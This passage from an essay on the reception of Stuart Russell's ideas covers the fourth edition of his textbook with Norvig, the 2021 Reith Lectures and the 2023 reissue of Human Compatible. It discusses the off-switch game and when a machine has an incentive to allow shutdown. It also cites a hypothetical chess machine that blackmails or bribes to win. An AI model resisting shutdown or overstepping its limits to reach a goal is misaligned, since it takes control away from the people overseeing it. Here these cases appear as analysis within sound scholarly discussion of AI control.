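The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a more specialised audience. Pearson lists its publication date as 28 April 2020, less than seven months after *Human Compatible*. The third edition had mentioned the possible dangers of superhuman AI mainly by reporting other people's views. In the fourth, Russell and Norvig make the argument themselves, in the first chapter. They call the standard model a useful guide that is "probably not the right model in the long run". Russell describes the textbook in stronger terms, saying that students learn from the start that the standard model is wrong.

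Russell and Norvig's first example is a self-driving car. If its only objective is safety, it should stay in the garage, because any journey carries some risk. Its designers therefore have to decide how much risk a journey is worth, and how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake its passengers. Even in chess, where the rules define winning, a machine that could act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent was thinking. Russell and Norvig say this would not be unintelligent, since it follows logically from making victory the machine's only objective. Leslie, who saw no intelligence in Russell's ocean-saving machine, would presumably have disagreed.

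Later chapters cover the off-switch game, assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning. In the introduction, Russell and Norvig say that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective. This is too simple, because a machine can be unsure exactly how good an action is but certain that it is good, and then it gains nothing by waiting, as in one version of the hotel example.

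Russell and Norvig are more open about the gaps, admitting that nearly all the technical material still uses the standard model. A chapter near the end covers the difficulty of learning preferences that may be inconsistent.

This also helps to answer an objection from the blog Bayesian Investor, whose author thought Russell was attacking a position few people defended. The blog argued that researchers use fixed objectives as a simple way to think about goals, not because they believe AI should be built that way. That may be what researchers think, but the techniques they teach and use still assume a fixed objective, and changing those techniques is much harder than changing researchers' minds.

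Pearson says that more than 1,500 universities use the textbook. This gives Russell's argument a far better route into the profession than any newspaper review, but a lecturer can easily teach search or neural networks without assigning the passages on beneficial machines. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many students have learned the argument, or how many of them now build machines differently.

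### The Reith Lectures and the 2023 reissue

In 2021 the BBC chose Russell to give the Reith Lectures, its annual series of radio talks by a leading thinker. He was the first computer scientist to do so, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). He spoke in Newcastle, Edinburgh, Manchester and London, and the BBC broadcast the lectures on Radio 4 and the World Service.

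New Statesman (2021) called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". Much like the book, they began with the dangers and ended with the remedy, so anyone who heard only the first would have missed Russell's proposal. That lecture, on 1 December, introduced AI and repeated his account of how social media algorithms change their users. The next two dealt with weapons and jobs. The fourth, listed for broadcast on 22 December in UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), was about keeping control of increasingly capable machines.

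The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* summarises all four lectures. In the last, Russell said the European Union had asked him whether Asimov's laws could become real laws. He replied that they were illogical and unworkable, and he offered his three principles instead. He thought businesses would have a strong financial reason to follow them, since a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. But he recognised that companies want to be first to market, so he called for codes of conduct.

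In this summary, the second principle includes a rule that the machine must always allow itself to be switched off. The wording may not be Russell's, and it changes the argument. In the book, the machine's willingness to be switched off is supposed to follow from its uncertainty rather than from a separate rule.

Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain on 28 September 2023, with a new cover and afterword. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the new edition without describing what Russell had added. In its description of the book, the publisher quotes McConnachie's "fascinating and significant", credited to the *Sunday Times*, but omits his complaints about the technical and philosophical parts. The publisher also claims that Russell's approach would "guarantee that machines pursue our objectives, not theirs", whereas Russell treats such a guarantee as a distant goal in the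 book.
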